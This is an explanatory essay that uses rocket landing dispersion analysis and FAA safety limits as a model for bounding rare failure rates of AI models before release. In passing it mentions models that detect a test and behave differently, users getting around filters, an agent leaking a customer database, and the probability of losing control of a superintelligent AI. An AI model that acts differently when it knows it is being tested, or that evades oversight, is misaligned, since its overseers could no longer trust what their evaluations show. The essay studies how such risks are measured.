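# Three-sigma dispersion analysis of rocket landings as a model for bounding rare AI failures before release

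## How a rocket's landing area is predicted, and what would correspond to it in AI

A dispersion analysis is a computer study of how far a flight may stray from its plan. Engineers simulate the same flight hundreds or thousands of times, with small random changes to the winds, thrust, mass and aerodynamics each time, and look at how widely the results spread. For a vehicle that comes back to Earth, the result that matters most to people on the ground is the landing footprint, the area that should contain a stated share of the landing points. Engineers often draw it as an ellipse stretched along the direction of flight.

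The practice is at least as old as the Moon landings. *Apollo 12 (Mission H-1) Spacecraft Dispersion Analysis* (Carman and Montez, 1969), published two weeks before Apollo 12 launched, reported 100 simulated descents of the lunar module. Each descent had its own random errors in the gyroscopes, the accelerometers, the landing radar, the engine, the navigation data and the slope of the ground. All 100 landed successfully. The ellipse for 99% of landings extended 3.2 nautical miles (5.9 km) ahead of and behind its centre, and 1.1 nautical miles (2 km) to either side. Simulating an accelerometer with a third of the original uncertainty in its bias reduced the distance ahead and behind to 1.2 nautical miles (2.2 km). The analysis could therefore already be used both to predict where the craft would land and to identify which component was worth improving.

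AI developers have a problem that looks similar. A language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, may answer nearly every request acceptably but occasionally produce something seriously harmful. Before releasing the model, the developer wants to know how often this will happen. Whether the rocket procedure can help depends on whether each of its parts has a counterpart in AI.

### From a planned flight to a footprint

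The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and re-entries in the United States. Its guidance for licence applicants, *Trajectory Analysis for Normal Flight* (2021), describes one acceptable way to do the analysis.

Predicting a rocket's landing area begins with the nominal trajectory, the planned flight with every input at its expected value. In this flight, every system performs exactly as designed, and the rocket is subject to gravity and drag but no wind.

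The next step is to list the factors that could make the real flight differ from the planned one. For a rocket, the largest is probably motor performance. Others include drag and lift, the mass of propellant, the response of the control system, navigation errors and the weather. Such a list could go on indefinitely, so the FAA offers a cut-off. Throughout the flight, engineers track the point where the vehicle would hit the ground if its thrust stopped at that moment. A factor counts as significant if it changes the spread in that point's sideways position, or in its speed along the track, by at least 1%.

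Some of these differences are variability, meaning that the operator will know them before deciding to fly. For example, a launch window may last for hours, but by the end of the countdown the operator knows the launch time to within microseconds. Others are uncertainty, meaning that they are still unknown when the flight begins, like the exact thrust the engine will deliver. Because an operator can decide not to fly in a known condition, such as a strong wind, the analysis treats each known condition as a separate planned flight that must be safe by itself. It includes uncertainties in the random draws, since the operator can't know before launch that a burn will be slightly weak and cancel the flight.

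Each uncertain input then needs a probability distribution, with a mean and a curve that gives the relative likelihood of each departure from it. Thrust data come from ground test firings, drag and lift from wind tunnels and computed airflow, sensor errors from manufacturers' specifications, and winds from weather records. Many inputs get a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and some get a uniform one, in which every value within a range is equally likely. The FAA wants best estimates with no added safety margin. Exaggerating the uncertainty spreads the simulated impacts over a larger area, so fewer of them fall near a ship close to the planned path, and the analysis underestimates the risk to that ship. An operator who wants more margin should keep the best-estimate distribution and use a wider limit, such as six sigma.

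The simulation tracks the vehicle in six degrees of freedom, three for its position and three for its orientation. It computes the forces and torques on the vehicle at one instant, advances its motion by a small time step, and repeats until landing. The guidance program steers throughout as it would in flight.

A vehicle's orientation can decide whether it survives. NASA's Stardust mission was designed to bring comet dust back to Utah in a capsule with no steering. Desai, Mitcheltree and Cheatwood (1997), in *Entry Dispersion Analysis for the Stardust Comet Sample Return Capsule*, found that under the original plan the capsule would pitch more than 70 degrees away from its direction of travel in the thin upper air, and might even enter backwards. A simulation that treats the capsule as a point could not have revealed this, because a point has no orientation. The remedy was to spin the capsule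 at 16 revolutions per minute instead of 5, and to add a small parachute to steady it lower down.

The computer then randomly draws one value for each input from its distribution, simulates the whole trajectory, records where it ends, and repeats the process with new values. If two inputs tend to vary together, it has to draw them together. The FAA considers 500 to 1,000 simulated flights typically adequate. Desai and colleagues identified 41 uncertain inputs and ran more than 3,200 simulated flights. Their three-sigma ellipse measured 83.5 km by 29.2 km and fit inside the military range in Utah, though it came close to one boundary.

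The same paper shows how much a footprint owes to the assumption that errors are independent. Before the random runs, the authors pushed each input to its three-sigma limit alone. Nine of them moved the landing point appreciably. The capsule's initial position and velocity accounted for about 27 km, and the east–west wind for about 26 km. Add up all nine displacements and the total is roughly 108 km. Yet the random runs put the three-sigma limit at only about 42 km from the target. Independent errors seldom all push the same way at full strength. When their effects are roughly proportional to their size, it is the squares that add:

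σ²(total) = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²

For Stardust's nine inputs, this rule gives about 48 km, not far from the simulated figure. If the errors had a common cause, the true figure could be much closer to 108 km.

### A thousand flights of the X-33

The X-33 was an uncrewed, reduced-scale prototype of a reusable launch vehicle, which Lockheed Martin designed for NASA. The plan was to launch it vertically from Edwards Air Force Base in California, take it to about 200,000 feet (61 km) and as fast as Mach 10.3, and have it land itself on a runway in Utah some 12 minutes later. With no pilot aboard, every simulated flight followed the same program and engineers could compare the flights directly. Williams (2001), in *A Monte Carlo Dispersion Analysis of the X-33 Simulation Software*, ran 1,000 of them. ("Monte Carlo" is the general name for calculation by repeated random draws.)

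A Lockheed Martin document gave the size of one standard deviation for each uncertain quantity. For every run, a script drew a random number z from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and set

input = nominal value + z × σ

The fore-and-aft position of the centre of gravity, for instance, had a σ of 0.267 feet for most of the flight, so a draw of z = 2 would shift it by about half a foot. The sigmas came from different sources. Engineers derived those for the 26 aerodynamic coefficients by comparing wind-tunnel predictions for earlier aircraft with how those aircraft behaved in flight. They based the sigma for the vehicle's weight on the tolerance of the scales, assuming the worst case. The engine maker supplied the figures for fuel flow.

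The method allowed for winds to be picked at random from a set of real observations, one for each run, while everything else followed a normal distribution. But the 1,000 runs that Williams reported included no winds and no variation in the small thrusters that help to control the vehicle. Leaving out wind is a serious omission for an unpowered vehicle gliding to a runway, because the results describe only the spread of flights through still air.

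Each run took about 15 minutes, so 1,000 in sequence would take about ten days. A run counted as a success if the vehicle never lost control and touched down with a sink rate below 6 feet per second and an airspeed between 160 and 190 knots. In 46 of the 1,000 runs, or 4.6%, the airspeed was outside its limits. A vehicle required to succeed 997 times in 1,000 could fail only three times. But this was preliminary software, and Williams kept even the most extreme random draws to have failures to study.

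The individual runs were in some ways more useful than the percentage. Nearly all the touchdowns were 20 to 30 feet left of the runway's centre line. Random variation should scatter landings to both sides, so a consistent offset points to a mistake. In this case, the guidance software and the model of the surroundings used different coordinates for the runway. In run 797, the vehicle may have gone out of control during the climb, with the uncertainty in one aerodynamic moment at about 2.5 sigma. That gave engineers a reason to study the vehicle's sensitivity to that moment separately.

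In run 492, the aerodynamic load rose far above the design limit about 450 seconds into the flight, and Williams judged that the vehicle had most likely been lost. The simulation still recorded a successful landing at 820 seconds, because the software did not model the vehicle breaking apart under excessive load. A score based only on the touchdown data would have passed the run. The run's inputs were also flawed. They put the centre of gravity about 3.3 sigma from its nominal place, and the engineers had entered that uncertainty twice, once under mass and once under propellant. They had noticed the double entry before the runs began and planned to correct it in a later version. The false success showed up in the record of that flight's aerodynamic load, but nobody can study such records for every run when there are millions.

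The project had lost its funding by the time the paper appeared, and no X-33 ever flew to test the prediction.

### What "three sigma" means

Sigma is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around a mean. Engineers use "three sigma" to mean "nearly always", but the share of outcomes it covers depends on what they are measuring.

Suppose touchdown speed follows a normal distribution and must stay within three standard deviations of its mean. Then 99.73% of outcomes are acceptable and 27 in 10,000 are not. Sink rate has only an upper limit, because unusually low values do no harm. If it is also normally distributed and its limit is three standard deviations above the mean, 99.865% of outcomes are acceptable and between 13 and 14 in 10,000 are not.

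A landing point has two coordinates, and this changes the answer. Let x be the error along the track and y the error across it, and divide each by its own standard deviation. The distance from the centre, measured in sigmas, is then

r = √(x²/σₓ² + y²/σᵧ²)

and the three-sigma ellipse is the set of points where r = 3. If the two errors are independent and normal, r has the probability density r·e^(−r²/2). Integrating this from 0 to k gives the share of landings inside the k-sigma ellipse:

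P(r ≤ k) = 1 − e^(−k²/2)

For k = 3, the ellipse contains 1 − e^(−4.5), or 98.9%, of landings. About one landing in 90 falls outside it, four times as many as if the single-axis figure of 99.73% applied. For example, a vehicle that lands 2.5 sigma too far and 2 sigma to the left is within three sigma on each axis but outside the ellipse.

Some published work confuses these figures. Desai and colleagues gave the Stardust capsule a 99.7% probability of landing inside its three-sigma ellipse, but 99.7% is the one-dimensional figure. If the errors were normally distributed, about 36 of the 3,200 simulated landings should have fallen outside the ellipse, whereas 99.7% would imply about 10. Carman and Montez avoided the problem in 1969 by labelling their ellipses with percentages. By the formula above, their 99% ellipse lies at 3.03 sigma, so it was almost exactly a three-sigma ellipse.

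All these percentages assume a normal distribution. Real distributions can have many more extreme outcomes than a normal one with the same standard deviation, in which case fewer outcomes fall within three sigma than the percentage implies. It is safer to state the share of outcomes directly instead of using sigma. Hanson and Beard, in *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, describe requirements that the vehicle meet a limit in at least a given percentage of cases, with a consumer risk of, for example, 10%. Consumer risk is the chance that a finite set of runs passes a design that does not meet the requirement, and engineers use it to determine how many runs they need.

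### The rule that the footprint must fit

For a quarter of a century, US regulations treated a landing site as suitable for a reusable launch vehicle only if the vehicle's predicted three-sigma dispersion fitted wholly within it (section 431.43(b)(1), *Reusable launch vehicle mission operational requirements and restrictions*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The site also had to be large enough to contain debris and any release of toxic material.

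The FAA's proposed rule referred to a three-sigma ellipse with a probability of 0.997, which commenters said was inaccurate. The final rule of September 2000 dropped the ellipse and applied the one-dimensional three-sigma probability to whether the vehicle lands inside the area, so no more than 3 landings in 1,000 could fall outside it. With an ordinary three-sigma ellipse, about 11 in 1,000 would be expected to fall outside. An ellipse has to extend to about 3.4 sigma to contain 99.7% of landings.

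That number held under two conditions. First, the FAA assumed no major system failure, so the calculation left out cases like NASA's Genesis capsule, whose parachutes never opened in 2004. A separate analysis covered the risk from failures. Second, the weather assumed in the simulation became a condition of the licence. If the applicant had simulated only certain winds, the vehicle could return only in those winds. This seems clever because the analysis did not have to cover every possible day, since the operator had promised to stay on the ground or in orbit on the days it left out.

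The rule stopped being a basis for licensing in March 2026. Operators with older licences had until 9 March to move to the newer Part 450 regulations, and on 17 March the FAA (2026) announced that all licensing would now take place under them. The FAA's *Streamlined Launch and Reentry License Requirements*, which created Part 450, lists Part 431 among the parts it amended. A related test was still in the regulations as of February 2026, when the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operational restrictions on a reentry site* (2000) limited a licensed re-entry site to vehicles whose three-sigma footprint fitted inside it.

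Dispersion analysis is still compulsory. Under the current Part 450 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, an operator must submit a nominal trajectory, a set of trajectories for variability and another for uncertainty, all in six degrees of freedom. However, the hazard areas that operators calculate must now contain, with 97% probability, all the dangerous debris from normal flight. This is looser than 99.7%, but operators must now also meet separate limits on the risk to the public.

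### The parts on the AI side

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to compute how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far. To produce an answer, the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore get different answers. Developers can reduce this randomness, but they usually leave some in.

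The input is the prompt, including any earlier conversation. Before releasing the model to the public or paying customers, the developer tests it by running it on many prompts. A grader, which can be a person, a simple program or another language model, decides whether each answer counts as a failure.

For a fixed prompt x, let p(x) be the per-prompt failure probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the failure in question. Let D(x) be the share of all prompts that are x. The failure rate in use is then the average

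P = Σ D(x) · p(x)

taken over every prompt that people send. Consider an invented assistant that answers 1 billion prompts a month and may produce at most ten severe failures in that time. P must not exceed 1 in 100 million. Very different assistants could meet that limit exactly. In one, every prompt carries the same tiny risk. In another, 1,000 prompts a month each have a 1% chance of a severe failure and all the others are harmless. A tester who happened not to try any of those 1,000 prompts would conclude that the second assistant never fails.

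The old landing rule allowed 3 misses in 1,000. At that rate the assistant would fail 3 million times a month, so the failure rate usually associated with "three sigma" can't be applied to AI, though the procedure might be.

An AI developer has an advantage over a rocket engineer because the developer can test the actual model that will be released. The X-33 simulation only approximated the vehicle, and in run 492 the simulated vehicle kept flying after the real one would have broken up. The AI developer still has to simulate the model's surroundings, including its users, their documents, and the software tools it operates.

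The analogy is weaker in two other ways. An engineer can average a thousand wind measurements and get a meaningful wind, but there is no average prompt, so AI has no obvious equivalent of a nominal trajectory. Engineers can also measure how far a landing point is from the edge of the permitted area, so near misses help them estimate the chance of a landing outside it. A grader's yes or no doesn't show how close an AI's output came to failing.

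The timing also differs. The FAA expects a separate trajectory analysis for every flight, with a fresh simulation during the countdown that uses the latest forecast. A developer decides on release once, for a billion prompts that nobody has yet written. The prompts are uncertain at release, but each one becomes known before the model answers it, like the wind on launch day, and the developer could still decline to answer. A filter that blocks certain requests would serve the same purpose as a wind limit.

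The table pairs each part of the procedure with its closest counterpart in AI. These pairings are a proposal, and the last column gives a reason each might fail.

| Dispersion analysis | Proposed counterpart in AI | Why the match might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal trajectory | The intended answer to an ordinary prompt | No prompt is the average of the others |
| Uncertain inputs, such as thrust and wind | Prompts, results from tools, and the random draws within each answer | The list may omit what matters most |
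| A distribution for each input | Records of past use; the model's own probabilities | New users may ask for new things |
| Simulation in six degrees of freedom | The unreleased model, running in imitated surroundings | The model may detect a test and behave differently |
| One simulated flight | One sampled answer to one prompt | Many answers may share a single hidden flaw |
| Landing criteria | The grader | Wrong verdicts may outnumber real failures |
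| Landing footprint | An upper bound on the failure rate | A yes-or-no verdict has no distance from the edge |
| Permitted landing area | At most ten severe failures in 1 billion prompts | The limit is far below what ordinary sampling reaches |
| Wind limits in the licence | Filters and restrictions on use | Users may find ways around them |

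## Choosing the failure to bound and the rate to tolerate

A three-sigma footprint shows how far landings spread, but whether that spread is safe depends on who is underneath. Suppose a vehicle misses its landing area 3 times in 1,000, and a miss would hurt anyone within a patch of 0.001 square kilometres, about a seventh of a football pitch. If the surrounding land has 1 person per square kilometre, the average number of people hurt per flight is

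0.003 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.000003

or 3 in a million. Beside a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, it is 3 in 1,000. The vehicle, the footprint and the number of sigmas are the same in both places. To tell an acceptable flight from an unacceptable one, a regulator also needs a limit on harm.

### The limits on public risk

In the United States those limits are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Launch and Reentry License Requirements* (2020). As the rules stood in June 2026, an operator could begin a launch or re-entry only if it met all of these:

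| At risk | Measure of risk | Maximum per launch or re-entry |
|---|---|---|
| The public as a whole | Expected number of casualties | 0.0001 |
| Staff of neighbouring operations, as a group | Expected number of casualties | 0.0002 |
| Any one member of the public | Probability of becoming a casualty | 1 in 1 million |
| Any one member of neighbouring staff | Probability of becoming a casualty | 1 in 100,000 |
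| Aircraft | Probability of a hit by dangerous debris | 1 in 1 million |
| Assets the government considers critical | Probability of ceasing to function | 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000 for a critical payload |

A casualty is a death or a serious injury. The expected number of casualties is an average over everything that might happen:

E = Σ pᵢ · cᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and cᵢ is the average number of casualties if it occurs. A 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting one person uses up the whole public limit, and so does a 1 in 1 million chance of hurting 100 people. The individual limit stops an operator from concentrating the danger on a few people. A farmer living alone under the flight path with a 1 in 20,000 chance of injury would add only half the permitted collective risk, but would face 50 times the permitted individual risk.

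The dispersion analysis supplies inputs to this sum. According to the FAA, engineers use the simulated normal flights to find the positions and velocities at which a failure might begin, then calculate where the debris would fall. They also use these flights to help determine which regions need population data, which areas to clear of ships and aircraft, and when to abort.

Average casualties can be low even when a terrible accident is possible, so operators must also protect the public against high-consequence events. According to the FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), these include incidents with multiple casualties, massive toxic exposures, extensive damage to property or the environment, or harm to national security or foreign policy. An operator can provide this protection with a system that ends the flight when it goes wrong, or by demonstrating that the vehicle is reliable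 enough. The third option, which uses c but not p, is to show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average if it happened.

A failure with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening that would hurt 0.05 people on average if it did adds 0.00005 to the expected casualties, half the public limit. But 0.05 is 50 times the threshold for average casualties if the failure happens, so the operator can't excuse the failure just by calculating that it is unlikely. This precaution is sensible because the probability is often the least certain number in the calculation, especially for a new vehicle.

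### Why a wider spread can be less cautious

As the FAA warns, exaggerating the dispersions lowers the computed risk to people near the planned path, and the effect can be large. If impacts follow a normal distribution with the same σ in both directions, the probability per square kilometre at a distance d from the planned point is

f(d) = e^(−d²/2σ²) / (2πσ²)

No single choice of σ is cautious for both a ship at the planned impact point and a town 4 km away. If the true σ is 1 km and the engineer enters 2 km, the computed risk falls to a quarter of its true value for the ship and rises about a hundredfold for the town. Even a slight widening of σ lowers the computed risk for everyone within about 1.4σ of the planned impact point.

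A developer could make a similar mistake in AI testing by replacing half of the ordinary prompts with hostile ones to make the test more demanding. If the model's worst fault is misreading dosage tables for ordinary users, the new test has half as many chances to find it. An average over the mixed set also gives ordinary use half its real weight. Hostile prompts are worth testing, but the developer should report the failure rates for hostile and ordinary prompts separately, then combine them, weighting each by the best estimate of how often that kind of prompt occurs.

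### What counts as a severe failure

The rocket rules count casualties per launch. An AI developer likewise has to define both the harmful event and the amount of use over which to count it.

For the invented assistant with 1 billion prompts a month, a severe failure means an answer that would probably kill or permanently injure someone if a person acted on it. For example, a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a small child, and the assistant gives the adult dose. The answer counts whether or not the parent follows it, because a developer can grade answers before release but can't observe what users would have done with them. A failure is therefore comparable to a piece of falling debris rather than a casualty. Estimating casualties also requires the fraction of these answers that lead to an injury. If that fraction were 1 in 100, ten failures a month would mean 1.2 injuries a year.

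The definition also needs a cut-off for severity. This definition excludes answers that would cause only a night of vomiting, and it gives the same weight to an answer that could kill one person as to one that could kill thousands. A developer worried about answers that could kill thousands would need a separate, much lower limit for them, for the same reason the FAA has separate rules for high-consequence events.

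Automated graders often produce a score, such as an estimated probability that the answer is dangerous, so the developer also has to decide how high the score must be to count as a failure. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real failures. Even if the grader wrongly flagged only one harmless answer in a million, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a month, against ten real failures. The requirement therefore has to state who makes the final decision. For medical answers, it might be two doctors who review everything the grader flags.

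### Per answer, per task or per year

The two-sided three-sigma standard would allow the assistant 2.7 million severe failures a month. Its actual limit of 1 in 100 million is 270,000 times stricter. On a normal curve with only an upper limit, this corresponds to about 5.6 sigma. But calling it a "5.6-sigma" requirement would be misleading, because a yes-or-no verdict provides neither a measured quantity nor a known distribution that far from the mean.

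"At most ten" could limit the average number of failures per month or the number in nearly every month. If the failures are independent and the true rate is exactly 1 in 100 million, the assistant will average ten a month but exceed ten in about 42% of months. Staying at or below ten in 95% of months would require an average of about 6.2, or a rate of 1 in 160 million. The FAA's limit on casualties is an average, and the simplest reading of the assistant's limit is that it is one too.

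The rate also depends on the unit of exposure. If p is the chance of failure in one answer and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n answers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is close to np when np is small. For a conversation with ten answers, 1 in 100 million becomes 1 in 10 million. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools. If each step had the same small chance of failure, a task with 1,000 steps would have a 1 in 100,000 chance. Over a year, the assistant would answer 12 billion prompts and fail about 120 times, so at least one failure is practically certain.

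All these figures describe the same assistant, and a developer could advertise whichever sounds best. The safest practice is to publish the rate together with the expected amount of use. The FAA's public limit is 0.0001 casualties per launch, so 1,000 launches a year, each at the limit, would cause one casualty every ten years on average. The assistant's limit per prompt is 10,000 times smaller, but it allows 120 failures a year because there are 12 million times as many prompts as launches.

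For agents, the whole task is usually a better unit than the step. An agent might copy a customer database in one step and publish the folder containing it 200 steps later. Neither step may look like a failure by itself, so multiplying the failure rate per step by the number of steps would miss the failure they produce together.

### Harms without a common scale

Engineers can compare a landing 2 km short with one 3 km long, and calculate a standard deviation from many such errors, because these errors are all distances. Counting casualties similarly makes different kinds of harm comparable. The US rules add the risks from inert debris, explosions, toxic releases and distant blast waves into one expected number of casualties.

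AI harms are harder to add up. Besides giving a wrong dose, an assistant might reveal a password, help with a fraud or delete a company's records. A developer could assign each harm a cost in money, but people would disagree about the amounts. Without a common scale, each kind of harm needs its own limit, and the total allowed grows with each kind added. If twenty kinds of severe failure were each limited to ten a month, the limits would together allow 200 a month.

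Comparing two versions of a model also requires judgement. If a new version reveals half as many passwords but gives twice as many dangerous doses, someone must decide how many revealed passwords are as bad as one dangerous dose before anyone can calculate which version is safer. Even the FAA does not convert every harm into casualties. It measures damage to critical assets separately, and its description of high-consequence events includes harm to foreign policy, which the casualty limits cannot measure.

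### What AI developers have to meet now

Since 16 AI developers signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies have published frameworks for managing severe risks. Many of these frameworks use capability thresholds, which are points at which a model can do something dangerous and the company must take extra precautions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", used for help with making biological weapons, identify a real concern but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. These thresholds compare the world with and without the model, but they set no maximum probability for the scenario.

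The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also states its safety standards in words. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that users and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy's numbers concern capability. For example, one threshold is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.

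Anthropic explains that AI is developing too fast to specify in advance which tests will be decisive, and acknowledges that people may differ widely on what makes a good risk assessment, as they already have. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was "very low". METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this. In August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of a different risk, from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". An outsider can't tell from those words alone whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

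The European Union has a more formal process, but it also leaves the limit to the developer. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is an optional way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate". They must also define measurable risk tiers, based at least partly on what the model can do, and explain how they use these or other criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they may not proceed.

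The Code requires a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and users who get around the safeguards. Signatories must report the margin they used, but the only standard for its size is that it be "appropriate". A company therefore chooses the limit and the margin and justifies both to the EU's AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission would begin enforcing the underlying rules. The Act has one firm number, 10²⁵ computing operations in training, above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk. That threshold determines which companies have extra duties but doesn't set how safe their models must be.

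### Whether a number would help

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, thinks society should set a maximum risk. In December 2025 testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he compared extinction with background risks such as asteroids and put the risk people would accept at closer to 1 in 100 million per year. He also argues, in a passage quoted in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million per year, the figure for extinction should be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

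Russell added that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. The article had just listed technology executives' estimates of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe, but without the time period needed to compare them with a yearly limit. Russell's ratio holds if the risk is 10% spread evenly over a century, but if the risk is 10% within ten years, the ratio would be ten times larger.

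Russell's 1 in 100 million is the same number as the assistant's limit, but his applies to the chance of extinction per year and the assistant's applies per answer. If the assistant's 12 billion answers a year were the only source of the risk, meeting Russell's limit would require a rate below about 1 in 10¹⁸ per answer, which no feasible number of test prompts could confirm.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligent AI, as reported in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which Tegmark co-wrote, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call this probability the "Compton constant". They note that other dangerous technologies already have numerical standards, such as US limits of 1 in 100,000 per hour for aircraft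 fatalities and 1 in 10,000 per year for reactor core damage.

The constant applies to a single attempt to control such a system, so the total risk also depends on the number of attempts. With a 10% chance of losing control each time, the chance of keeping control falls below half after seven attempts. In PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, Tegmark argues that it is not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it", and that an agreed method of calculation would create political pressure to act.

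The story behind the name is a reason to be cautious about such numbers. The physicist Arthur Compton supposedly approved the first atomic test after calculating the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. Engels and colleagues give that chance as less than 3 in 100,000, Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* as slightly less than 1 in 3 million, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* as slightly less than 3 in a million. The highest of these figures is about 90 times the lowest. The calculation may also never have been done. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal, and the Inside Science article includes a denial by Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb. He wrote that there had never been any such probability because igniting the atmosphere was simply impossible.

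Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports figures from around 10% to 99.99%, while AI researcher Yann LeCun considers catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has suggested 10% to 20%, called such estimates "a wild guess". Russell agrees that a percentage is very hard to calculate, partly because nobody understands how the systems work.

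This objection counts strongly against the estimates but less strongly against having a limit. Society can set a maximum tolerable risk of 1 in 100 million without knowing the present risk, and then require developers to show that they are below it. The difficulty is deciding what evidence would be enough. The US launch rules require a statistically valid analysis whose results are consistent with, or more cautious than, those from past accidents, tests or other sound benchmarks. A developer could try to meet that standard for dangerous medical answers, because doctors can recognise them and they will recur in use. A Compton constant calculated today would not meet it, because there are no past cases of permanently losing control over a superintelligence to check it against.

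Developers can still borrow the FAA's approach to high-consequence events and limit the damage without relying on the probability. For example, a company might let an agent spend no more than $100 without a person's approval. It could check that limit before release even if it didn't know how often the agent would try to exceed it.

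## Which inputs and failures can be sampled

Checking a limit on a failure rate is harder than checking a spending cap, because the developer needs a sample of the conditions the model will be used in, in roughly the proportions in which they will occur. Rocket engineers need such a sample for every input to a simulated flight, and they have measurements for most inputs.

### The rocket engineer's list

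The FAA names six groups of uncertain inputs and suggests where engineers should get the figures for each:

| Input | What can differ from the plan | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|
| Motor performance | Strength and direction of the thrust | Test firings on the ground, then earlier flights |
| Aerodynamics | Drag and lift | Computed airflow, wind tunnels, flight data |
| Mass | Mass and density of the propellant as loaded | The range that ground crews may load |
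| Control | Nozzle and fin movements, hydraulic pressure, response time | Test firings, drop tests, numerical models |
| Navigation | Drift and noise in the sensors, precision of GPS | Manufacturers' specifications, published standards |
| Atmosphere | Wind, air density, temperature | Weather balloons, a global atmospheric model, forecasts |

Even good measurements apply only to some flights. Engineers should use a wind record only for flights at the same time of year and within 50 to 100 miles of the balloon that recorded it. Over the oceans, where there are often too few balloon records, they use random wind profiles from a computer model of the atmosphere.

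To apply the FAA's 1% test, engineers first simulate a set of flights with the uncertainties they expect to dominate, such as the strength and direction of the thrust. They then add a group of related inputs, such as the lift coefficients, simulate another set and compare the two spreads. If the first set has a standard deviation of σ, and the new inputs are independent and would produce a spread of s by themselves, the combined spread is

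√(σ² + s²)

This is 1% larger than σ when s is about 0.14σ. An input can therefore have about a seventh of the effect of all the main ones combined and still fall below the cut-off. Fifty inputs of that size would together widen the spread by about 42%, which is a good reason to test related inputs as a group.

The FAA wants at least 95% confidence in the comparison. If engineers make fresh random draws for each set, distinguishing a 1% difference from chance takes about 40,000 flights per set. If they use the same draws for the inputs that both sets share, about 800 are enough.

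An AI developer could run a similar test by changing one input, such as the wording of the model's instructions, and measuring whether the failure rate changes. This works for common failures, but it could easily miss an input that causes rare ones. Suppose one prompt in 10 million contains an unusual abbreviation for micrograms, and the invented assistant misreads it every time and gives a dangerous dose. A test of 100,000 prompts would probably not include the abbreviation. At 1 billion prompts a month, the abbreviation would cause 100 severe failures a month, ten times the limit.

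### Known before the decision, or unknown until afterwards

Engineers treat variability and uncertainty differently in the calculation. *Treatment of Uncertainty in Flight Safety Analysis* (Larson and Wilde, 2021) gives the example of a rocket launched from a ship. The ship drifts, so the operator specifies a box of sea from which the rocket may launch. The ship's position is variability, so engineers simulate launches from the corners of the box as separate planned flights, each with its own random errors in thrust and guidance.

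Engineers set hazard areas by averaging over the uncertainty in each planned flight, then taking the worst result across the flights. A low risk at one corner of the box can't offset a high risk at another, because the ship might be at the dangerous corner on the day of the flight.

Confusing the two has caused trouble in rocketry. The FAA's *Handling Variability and Uncertainty in Flight Safety Analysis* (2023) warns that the term "three-sigma trajectory" has "no meaningful definition". Operators had used sets of such trajectories to represent uncertainty, variability and the limits of a useful mission, which are normally quite different. The technical terms "aleatory" and "epistemic" don't reliably separate the two either, because the FAA's 2021 guidance applies "aleatory" to what the operator will know before flight, while Larson and Wilde apply it to randomness that remains.

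### Six sources of variation in an AI test

The random sampling of an answer is the one source whose distribution is **known** exactly. For a prompt x and an answer made of the fragments t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, the probability of the whole answer is

P(t₁ | x) · P(t₂ | x, t₁) · … · P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

and the model computes every term. No rocket input is as well specified as this. But even if each of 300 fragments had a 90% chance of being chosen, the complete answer would have a probability of only about 2 in 100 trillion. There are far too many possible answers to add up the dangerous ones, although it is easy to draw answers at random. The developer must also test with the same sampling settings that users will get, because changing them changes the probabilities.

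A developer can at best estimate the distribution of prompts from records of what people have asked before. Prompts also differ in more ways than winds do, and the choice of records matters a lot.

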